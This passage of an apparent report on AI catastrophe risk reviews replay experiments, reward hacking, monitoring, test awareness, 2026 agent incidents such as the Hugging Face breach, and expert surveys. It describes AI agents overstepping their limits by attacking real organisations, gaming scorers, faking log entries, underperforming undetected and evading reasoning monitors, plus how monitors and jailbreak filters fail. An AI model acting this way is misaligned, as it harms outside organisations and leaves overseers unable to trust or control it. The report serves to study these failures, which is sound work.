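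By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation built from the company's internal coding tasks. A blog post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. Astra's rate was therefore about 0.06%, compared with AISI's 29.2%.

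The two results are compatible. Most coding work gives a model little reason to attack anyone, while AISI asked for offensive work and tested whether the model stayed within its limits. Astra may well behave better than Sol in routine work and worse in a hard security exercise. The security exercise matters more for catastrophic risk, since average behaviour over routine tasks can improve while the worst cases get worse. Even at the low rate, a million routine tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. Astra's 34 flags included one for using a service credential to read private messages and another for changing a deployment script to bypass a safeguard.

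### Replaying a run with different evidence

After several Claude models attacked real systems during misconfigured security exercises, Anthropic ran better-controlled comparisons, which it described in an assessment published in September 2026. Its researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, edited the evidence it saw, and checked whether it continued the attack. The model and its history stay the same, so if the behaviour changes over enough replays, the edit is the likely cause.

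Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly concluded that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, had written repeatedly that its environment was simulated. Clearer evidence that this was false led it to acknowledge possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

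The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often during the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also withdrew its earlier account, in which it had taken the model's statements about being in a simulation at face value.

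Results from a third model, an internal research model, show why single runs are weak evidence. In the original run, the model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, which looked like good judgement, but it continued the attack in most replays.

AISI used the same approach on a separate incident, in which agents in its own testing had acted against real people. It gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far and repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real human being with no connection to the test. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, in The Indian Express, reports that this did not lower the attack rate. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then proceed with it. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic also replayed this incident,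 and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, against 0–13% for three other models. The attack rate therefore depended far more on which model was used than on what the model was told about its target, which is a reason to look for precautions in training and outside controls and to expect less from warnings in the prompt.

These experiments support one part of the theory of power-seeking. Mythos 5 used harmful means that nobody had asked for to finish an assigned task. But in the incidents it assessed, Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. Carlsmith's catastrophe scenario requires systems that seek power and hide this until they can win, and recklessness in a security exercise is weak evidence of such behaviour.

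### Changing the training

Anthropic then rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations and ran its newer models through them. In one exercise, whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These two models differ from Mythos 5 in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement. Anthropic tested one possible cause more directly by adding exercises in aligned behaviour to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation kept out of training. The researchers think it may explain some of the improvement, though they found no single root cause for the original problem.

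One possible cause of cases like this is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by editing a software test instead of fixing the software. Another Anthropic study from 2025 examined how learning to reward hack in realistic training can lead to wider misalignment. Researchers have since tried inoculation prompting, which openly asks for the bad behaviour during training to make it rarer in use. They hope that a model that cheats when asked will learn less of a general tendency to cheat.

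*Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests that common interventions can hide misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of ordinary conversations before an intervention and in none afterwards, but still misbehaves whenever a prompt resembles the tasks on which it learned to cheat. Testers who use only ordinary prompts would wrongly conclude that the misalignment was gone. A convincing before-and-after comparison therefore has to include prompts that resemble the original training.

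Training seems to work better against some narrower problems. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker and reports that the share of these attacks they resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts the failure rate by a factor of about eighteen. Its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse, are harder to interpret. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra could not simply have memorised them. But OpenAI had instructed the attackers to defeat earlier models, which makes the newer model look better in any comparison.

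### Monitors and filters outside the model

A safeguard can also work when the model itself misbehaves. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the records of its incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. The cyber classifiers it ships with another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and a classifier for dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two. This is the closest evidence here to a direct measurement of what a safeguard adds, and the result is encouraging. However, the sample is very small, Anthropic chose it after the fact, and known incidents are easier to catch than new ones.

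Another monitor reads a model's written reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. In terms of the Swiss cheese model, a weakness in one layer of protection had created a weakness in the next.

Adding to this concern, OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Because the researchers asked for the evasion, these results show that Astra can evade monitoring, not that it tends to. Still, a developer that relies on reading a model's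 reasoning has less protection with Astra than it had with the previous model.

Filters against misuse have become harder to beat. Testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) for one generation of models and several hours for a later one. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the improvement at roughly 40-fold, but adds that every system AISI tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Several hours of work may deter a casual user, but a determined group could easily spend that long. Another approach is to remove hazardous material from the training data. In October 2026, AISI judged this effective and selective for protein models that anyone can download. The protection might not last, because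 a user can train such a model further and restore some of the removed capability.

### A randomised trial with novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured what people could do with help from AI models, whereas tests of misuse usually measure the models' knowledge. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that model the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

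The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the trial found no benefit, but the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

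The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Secondary results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks, chosen after the researchers had seen the data, estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AISI's main finding in December 2025 was that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work once out of their reach. That is broadly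 compatible with these results, because AI can help with individual steps even when hardly anyone finishes the sequence.

The internet group had no AI, so its results show what a perfect block on AI would achieve. For people and models like these, no filter or identity check could have prevented more than the gap between the groups, which was indistinguishable from zero. This is evidence against a high p₀ for misuse by novices in mid-2025.

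The trial is weaker evidence about the present. It used models available between June and August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was released on 7 August, only two weeks before the trial ended. Participants often failed to get accurate help, particularly with DNA assembly, where the models frequently produced wrong sequences. They rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Better models or more skilled users might do much better. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, so even a large effect would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon. Hong and colleagues say that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The result also does not cover experts, who can recognise a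 wrong answer and ask a better question.

### When a model recognises a test

AI models often show signs of detecting that they are being evaluated. This test awareness can distort results in either direction. A model might behave well because it is being observed, or badly because the scenario isn't real. Test awareness can also make an ineffective safeguard look effective. In the invented example below, training only makes a model better at detecting tests.

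| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs the model recognises as tests | 20% | 80% |
| Misbehaviour when it recognises a test | 2% | 2% |
| Misbehaviour when it does not | 12% | 12% |
| Misbehaviour the testers measure | 10% | 4% |

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a stress test that compared rates of covert action before and after deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. The models sometimes recognised that they were in a test. The measured rate could therefore fall by more than half, for example, while the rate in situations the model takes to be real stays at 12%.

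Anthropic's simulated replications have the opposite problem. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They might have stopped if the targets had been real, in which case the 30% figure is far too high. But Mythos 5 had made the same statement on the real internet, so a model's claim to be in a simulation is not enough reason to discount a run.

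It is difficult to hide from a model that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sealed environment and tried to conceal who was running it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Asking the model directly is also inconclusive. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. OpenAI measures how often a model's written reasoning mentions grading or monitoring, but this measure misses cases where the model recognises a test without writing that down.

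Replays make it harder for a model to tell that it is in a simulation, because they start from situations that really occurred and so contain authentic details. Researchers can also vary how real the target looks. AISI still warns that its models may have acted differently because of signs that they were in a simulation, and that the models' written reasoning alone cannot establish why they acted as they did.

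### From a simulated attack to a catastrophe

Minor rule-breaking is common enough to measure well. The Decoder reports that all five models in one set of AISI security tests cheated, with rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, using shortcuts or prohibited actions in 67 of 475 runs. Cheating in an exercise takes one bad action, whereas a catastrophe takes a long series of them while people try to stop it, so these rates are not estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

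Simulations usually leave out security specialists. In December 2026, AISI's hardest published cyberattack test used a simulated company network that specialists had helped to secure. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of their target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168. The testers had asked for the attack, so the test measures capability, not misalignment, but the results weaken the objection that models are too incompetent to do serious damage.

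AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff or AI system to respond to an intrusion. The network was small, and an error in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. Repeating the experiment with such a team would show how much protection people provide. Restoring the models' safeguards as well would bring the experiment closer to the conditions under which companies release these systems.

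## Real incidents involving AI agents in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations, usually without being asked to. Unlike simulations, these incidents involved real defenders and whatever precautions companies had actually taken. The best documented is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI has published its own findings, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did from their messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI systems.

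### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness, which it must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, many of which were probably impossible. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

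OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers to see what the models could do without them. The evaluation also lacked the instructions and automatic reviewer that restrain OpenAI's commercial products, and the monitors that read models' written reasoning did not cover it. The main barrier left was the sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. It had no direct internet connection, but agents could fetch software from a shared package server, which could reach the internet.

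OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the server to get onto the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some of this activity.

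On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' access. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, but the leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand its significance. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

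The next day, an agent stuck on an impossible task started a new board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used it by 13 July, and that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They kept going because they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have. The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping that records of other people's runs would reveal how the scorer worked.

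On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board. A day later, agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its servers. Within 13 hours they went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined in anyway. One hesitated over harming real infrastructure, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But when Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, they found that over 90% soon joined it.

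Many of the runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. It announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had begun attacking the company's own internal systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI matched credentials its agents had stolen with ones Hugging Face knew it had lost.

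The agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle users' datasets), downloaded four private code repositories and taken credentials for other internal systems. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to cybersecurity benchmarks. This was a serious security breach, but the damage was far from catastrophic.

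### Why the agents attacked and what might have stopped them

OpenAI says a primary driver of the attack was agents looking up solutions online, though it acknowledges that most of the agents already had the right flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The difference matters for prevention, because better protection for the answer key would not have stopped agents that already had the answers.

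The behaviour probably came from training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the environment that held the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI found that such illicit probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, as did serious cases of unauthorised communication.

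The agents sought resources such as credentials and administrator rights, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access for the group. Others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, because the results might help other agents cheat. At least 20% of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

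This goes beyond Anthropic's incidents, in which the company found neither coordination between agents nor attempts to evade oversight. It is still some way from Carlsmith's scenario. The agents discussed their plans openly in reasoning that OpenAI could read, and they did not hide a long-term aim of taking power from people. People lost control of the agents for several days, but once OpenAI noticed, it could regain control by ending their runs, deleting the accounts they had created and locking away the model.

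OpenAI also estimated what some of the missing precautions would have achieved. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These estimates are unusually useful evidence about precaution because they concern specific measures and a real incident. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the second estimate is probably too optimistic. An alert also achieves little if nobody acts on it, and after the alert on 27 June, staff found the cause but let the run continue.

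### Other tests that reached real organisations

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. The models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the victims had not noticed, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the tests dated back to April and that a malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Only one of the three models involved stopped by itself.

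AISI gave agents live internet access in 122 test runs, and agents in its testing acted against real people and a real software project on GitHub. AISI sells no products and its job is to test dangerous models, so neither commercial haste nor inexperience explains the incident well. Wijk and colleagues also cite AISI's incident report when they note that other companies' agents have improvised message boards.

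In September OpenAI apologised to Australia because its agents had accessed four government websites. One was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An agent bypassed the portal's controls and accessed non-public files (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files*, 2026). Agents also wrote files inside the system, but OpenAI found no evidence that they had accessed anyone's medical records.

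India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, described a similar problem on 15 October. Several AI companies had told it that their agents had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the agents read personal data and confidential business records, using credentials left exposed in places such as public code repositories. None of the organisations had noticed. In one case, agents working with information from an American company ended up in the systems of an Indian firm that did back-office work for it. According to The Indian Express's *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, a senior official said that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that the damage was fairly limited.

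OpenAI tightened its security after July, but on 20 September an agent in a training run still escaped its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, OpenAI detected the escape much faster than in July but was still slow to stop the run.

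### Agents under human direction

In a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, by contrast, people used the agents deliberately. Anthropic detected the campaign that September and in November attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. They got the model to do the work by presenting it as defensive security testing and splitting it into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, though it sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the victims.

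Criminals have since used agents on a larger scale. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes a September 2026 campaign against print-management software that compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries, according to the security firm GreyNoise. At one American high school, the attacker took control of the network's administrator accounts within seven minutes of getting in. The security consultant David Kennedy said on television that, in another case, agents stole a company's data and encrypted its files within 14 minutes. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* notes that nobody has independently verified his account, so it deserves little weight for now.

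| Case | Intended task | Failed precaution | Actual harm | What stopped it or brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Exploit flaws in test software | Sandbox; staff did not act fully on early alerts | Theft of private code, credentials and some data | Hugging Face cut access; OpenAI's decisive alert came six days later |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | Security exercises | Test set-up allowed access to real systems | Breaches of three organisations; malicious package ran on 15 systems | One model stopped by itself; Anthropic disclosed the breaches |
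| AISI's tests, 2026 | Security tests with live internet access | No barrier between agents and real targets | Actions against real people and a GitHub project | AISI reported the incident |
| Australian websites, disclosed September 2026 | Internal testing, according to California's complaint | OpenAI's containment and the Medicare portal's controls | Access to non-public files; no sign of access to patient records | OpenAI disclosed the access and apologised |
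| Indian organisations, disclosed October 2026 | Research and evaluation | Limits on the agents' tasks; victims' protection of credentials | Access to personal data and confidential records | AI companies' internal reviews |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Spying disguised as security testing | The model's refusals and Anthropic's screening | Break-ins at a few of about thirty targets | Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts |

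### The dispute over what the incidents mean

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, see incidents like these as early warnings of larger failures. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks it might be the last warning people get. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* presents it as a textbook case of an AI trying to succeed at its task in ways its creators did not intend. The worry is that the same kind of training, applied to more capable models, will produce the same behaviour with worse results.

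A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal disputes this reading. Its two authors have spent much of their careers challenging environmentalist predictions of technological catastrophe, and they say they have no special expertise in AI. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They argue that training rewarded undetected cheating and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a badly secured sandbox. They say every high-profile incident involved models in training or testing, and they find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

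The essay is largely right about the circumstances. The Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic, AISI and Indian cases all happened during research or testing, and so did the Australian case, according to California's complaint. Safeguards also matter. OpenAI's estimate of a hundredfold reduction and Anthropic's tests of its classifiers on its own incidents both support the essay on this point. The espionage campaign did involve a commercial product with its normal safeguards, but people were directing it, which fits the essay's view that human misuse is the more obvious danger.

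However, knowing that an agent was being tested is little comfort to the organisation it broke into. The essay compares these tests to flying prototype aircraft to find out when they fail. If a prototype crashes into a neighbouring town instead of on its test range, the test itself has failed too. Companies will keep running models without some of their safeguards because they need to measure what those models can do. They also test their most capable models before releasing them to the public. Internal tests can therefore involve the most capable models with the fewest restrictions, so a serious failure could plausibly begin there.

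Poor security explains some cases better than others. The Indian organisations had left credentials exposed, and the companies in Anthropic's incidents had weak passwords. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* relays a Reuters report in which five people familiar with the matter said that security concerns, including insufficient checks on software tools, had reached OpenAI's executives and board. OpenAI replies that separate systems protect its most sensitive projects. In the Hugging Face attack, though, the agents also found flaws that neither the software's makers nor its users had known about. Good security would have reduced the harm in all of these cases, but it wouldn't have changed the agents' readiness to go beyond their tasks, which was clear in the replays of Mythos 5.

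The case for treating these incidents as early warnings is strongest for Hugging Face, where agents worked together to do things that a single agent probably could not have done. It is also fairly strong for the Anthropic and AISI cases, because models with access to dangerous tools disregarded harm to outsiders. It is weaker for India, where agents mostly used access that someone had left open, and for Australia, where the known harm was small. The espionage campaign is a warning about what hostile states can do with obedient agents, which is a different danger from loss of control.

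Whether the agents had their own volition matters less than the essay implies, because a system that attacks a hospital to raise its score does the same damage with or without anything like a will. The essay also calls misalignment incoherent, because people apply the word both to models that follow harmful instructions and to models that ignore good ones. The complaint about loose usage is fair, but misalignment and misuse are easy to separate here. The agents were misaligned because nobody intended the means they used against Hugging Face, whereas a terrorist who gets a model's help on request is misusing it.

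There is less disagreement about catastrophe than about extinction. The essay accepts that AI creates real risks and says that a nuclear war would be unthinkable even if it left survivors. It correctly argues that these incidents do not show how AI could cause extinction, since none of the agents had either the means or a plan to kill large numbers of people. The incidents do not settle whether a future system might have both.

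### Inference from near misses

A near miss is an event in which some precautions failed but the harm stayed small. It can prove that a mechanism is possible. Since July 2026, it has been hard to doubt that supposedly isolated agents would find one another, divide up the work and attack an outside company, though a reader could reasonably have doubted it before. A near miss can also identify weak controls. The June alert shows that monitoring is not enough unless someone has clear authority, and a reason, to stop a run.

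It is harder to learn how close an event came to being much worse. That depends partly on what ended it. The Hugging Face attack slowed partly because many runs stopped for reasons the investigators could not explain, and an unexplained stop is not a reliable safeguard. But the agents were also trying to pass a test, and they focused less on Hugging Face as the attack yielded no information about the scorer. Given more time, they might have done more damage or moved on to another way of cheating.

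We can learn even less about the probability of catastrophe from a count of near misses. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. None of these incidents became a catastrophe. Suppose there were exactly 80, each with the same independent chance of becoming one. If that chance were 3%, the probability of getting through all 80 without a catastrophe would be about 9%. If it were one in a million, the probability would be over 99.99%. The record is compatible with both values, but another 80 incidents would carry about a 91% chance of catastrophe at the higher value and less than 0.01% at the lower one.

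Even this calculation wrongly treats the incidents as interchangeable. To cause a pandemic, an agent that reads files on a statistics website would need different abilities and access, not just better luck, and people would have to fail to stop it at several further stages. A useful estimate has to cover those stages separately, as Carlsmith tries to do, and these incidents provide almost no data on the last stages.

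The incidents should still change people's estimates somewhat. Suppose there are two theories, a pessimistic one on which an attack like the one in July was 90% likely by the end of 2026, and an optimistic one on which it was 60% likely. Someone who gave the pessimistic theory a 10% probability before the attack should now give it about 14%. The change is small because an attack was likely under both theories. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, argued that a dangerous system would fail at something minor before it could cause a disaster, and the July attack fits that prediction. It fits less well with their expectation that organisations would demand evidence of reliability before giving systems important access, since OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server.

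### Which incidents become public

At the time of California's lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents, about a third of the 80 alleged in the complaint. The alleged incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These figures measure different things, so they cannot be combined into a rate.

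If companies publish mainly the most harmful incidents, the public will underestimate how often agents escape but overestimate how serious the average escape is. If companies withhold embarrassing incidents, the public will underestimate both. Few reports give even a rough total number of runs, which is needed to calculate how often incidents occur. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents. If that means at least 20,000, the 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6% of them.

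Victims cannot report intrusions they do not know about. In the Indian cases and Anthropic's three breaches, the organisations learned of the intrusions only because AI companies had looked for them. A company that never reviews its agents' activity could therefore have a cleaner public record than one that investigates and discloses what it finds. This makes comparisons between companies unreliable and partly supports OpenAI's complaint, reported by Inc. Russia, that California's lawsuit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem.

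Outside investigators help, but OpenAI set the terms of the Hugging Face inquiry. It chose which dates the inquiry covered and could redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they note. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts to study. They had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and found its analysis often unreliable. They also acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected some of their drafting decisions.

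The inquiry left out some of the questions most relevant to catastrophe. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover the second question and trace the behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give METR and three other organisations deeper access to its internal models and training data. OpenAI can still withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

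## Expert surveys and forecasts of catastrophe

Incidents provide almost no data on the last stages of a catastrophe, so researchers also ask people how likely one is. Some poll large numbers of AI researchers, while others ask smaller groups, often including superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), about specific scenarios. The answers are judgements that depend heavily on the question and who answers it.

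### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, describes the latest edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. Respondents answered in December 2024, before any of the incidents in the previous section. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

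The best-known question is how likely further progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the 2023 median as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The median doubled, but this may reflect only a small shift in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If many of them choose 5% or 10%, a small shift can move the median from one to the other. The mean rose by only about two points.

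Respondents disagreed in both surveys. In 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. In the 2024 survey, across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

Popular accounts often leave out the word "disempowerment". TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes the campaigner Aaron Scher describing the median view as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". A researcher who expects AI systems to take power without killing anyone could answer 50% to the survey's question and 0% to Scher's version. The survey's question also sets no deadline and specifies no precautions, so the 10% is neither p₀ (the risk without further precaution) nor p₁ (the risk with it).

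Changing the wording of a question can change the answer a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that gave different versions of a question to random subsets of respondents. The median probability that AI advances would cause an outcome as bad as extinction was 5%, but it was 10% when the question named human inability to control future AI systems as the cause. The specific case cannot be more likely than the general one, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome. Naming a mechanism probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance.

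Questions about timing show an even larger effect. Respondents to the 2024 survey forecast an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance that machines could take over every *occupation* only by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain as a considered view of the future.

Estimates also depend on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among people who chose to attend a discussion of AI risk at Harvard and answered a slightly altered version of the general question before it began. AI Impacts chose its sample much more carefully, but nine in ten invitees did not reply, and researchers at leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting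 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. This could push risk estimates either way, because someone who expects very powerful AI may also expect it to be dangerous.

When asked about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% of respondents to the 2024 survey thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Most respondents (72%) supported more safety research, but they were divided on pace, with 34% preferring faster development, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted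 after the incidents of 2026, but the two surveys used different questions, so they are not good evidence of a trend.

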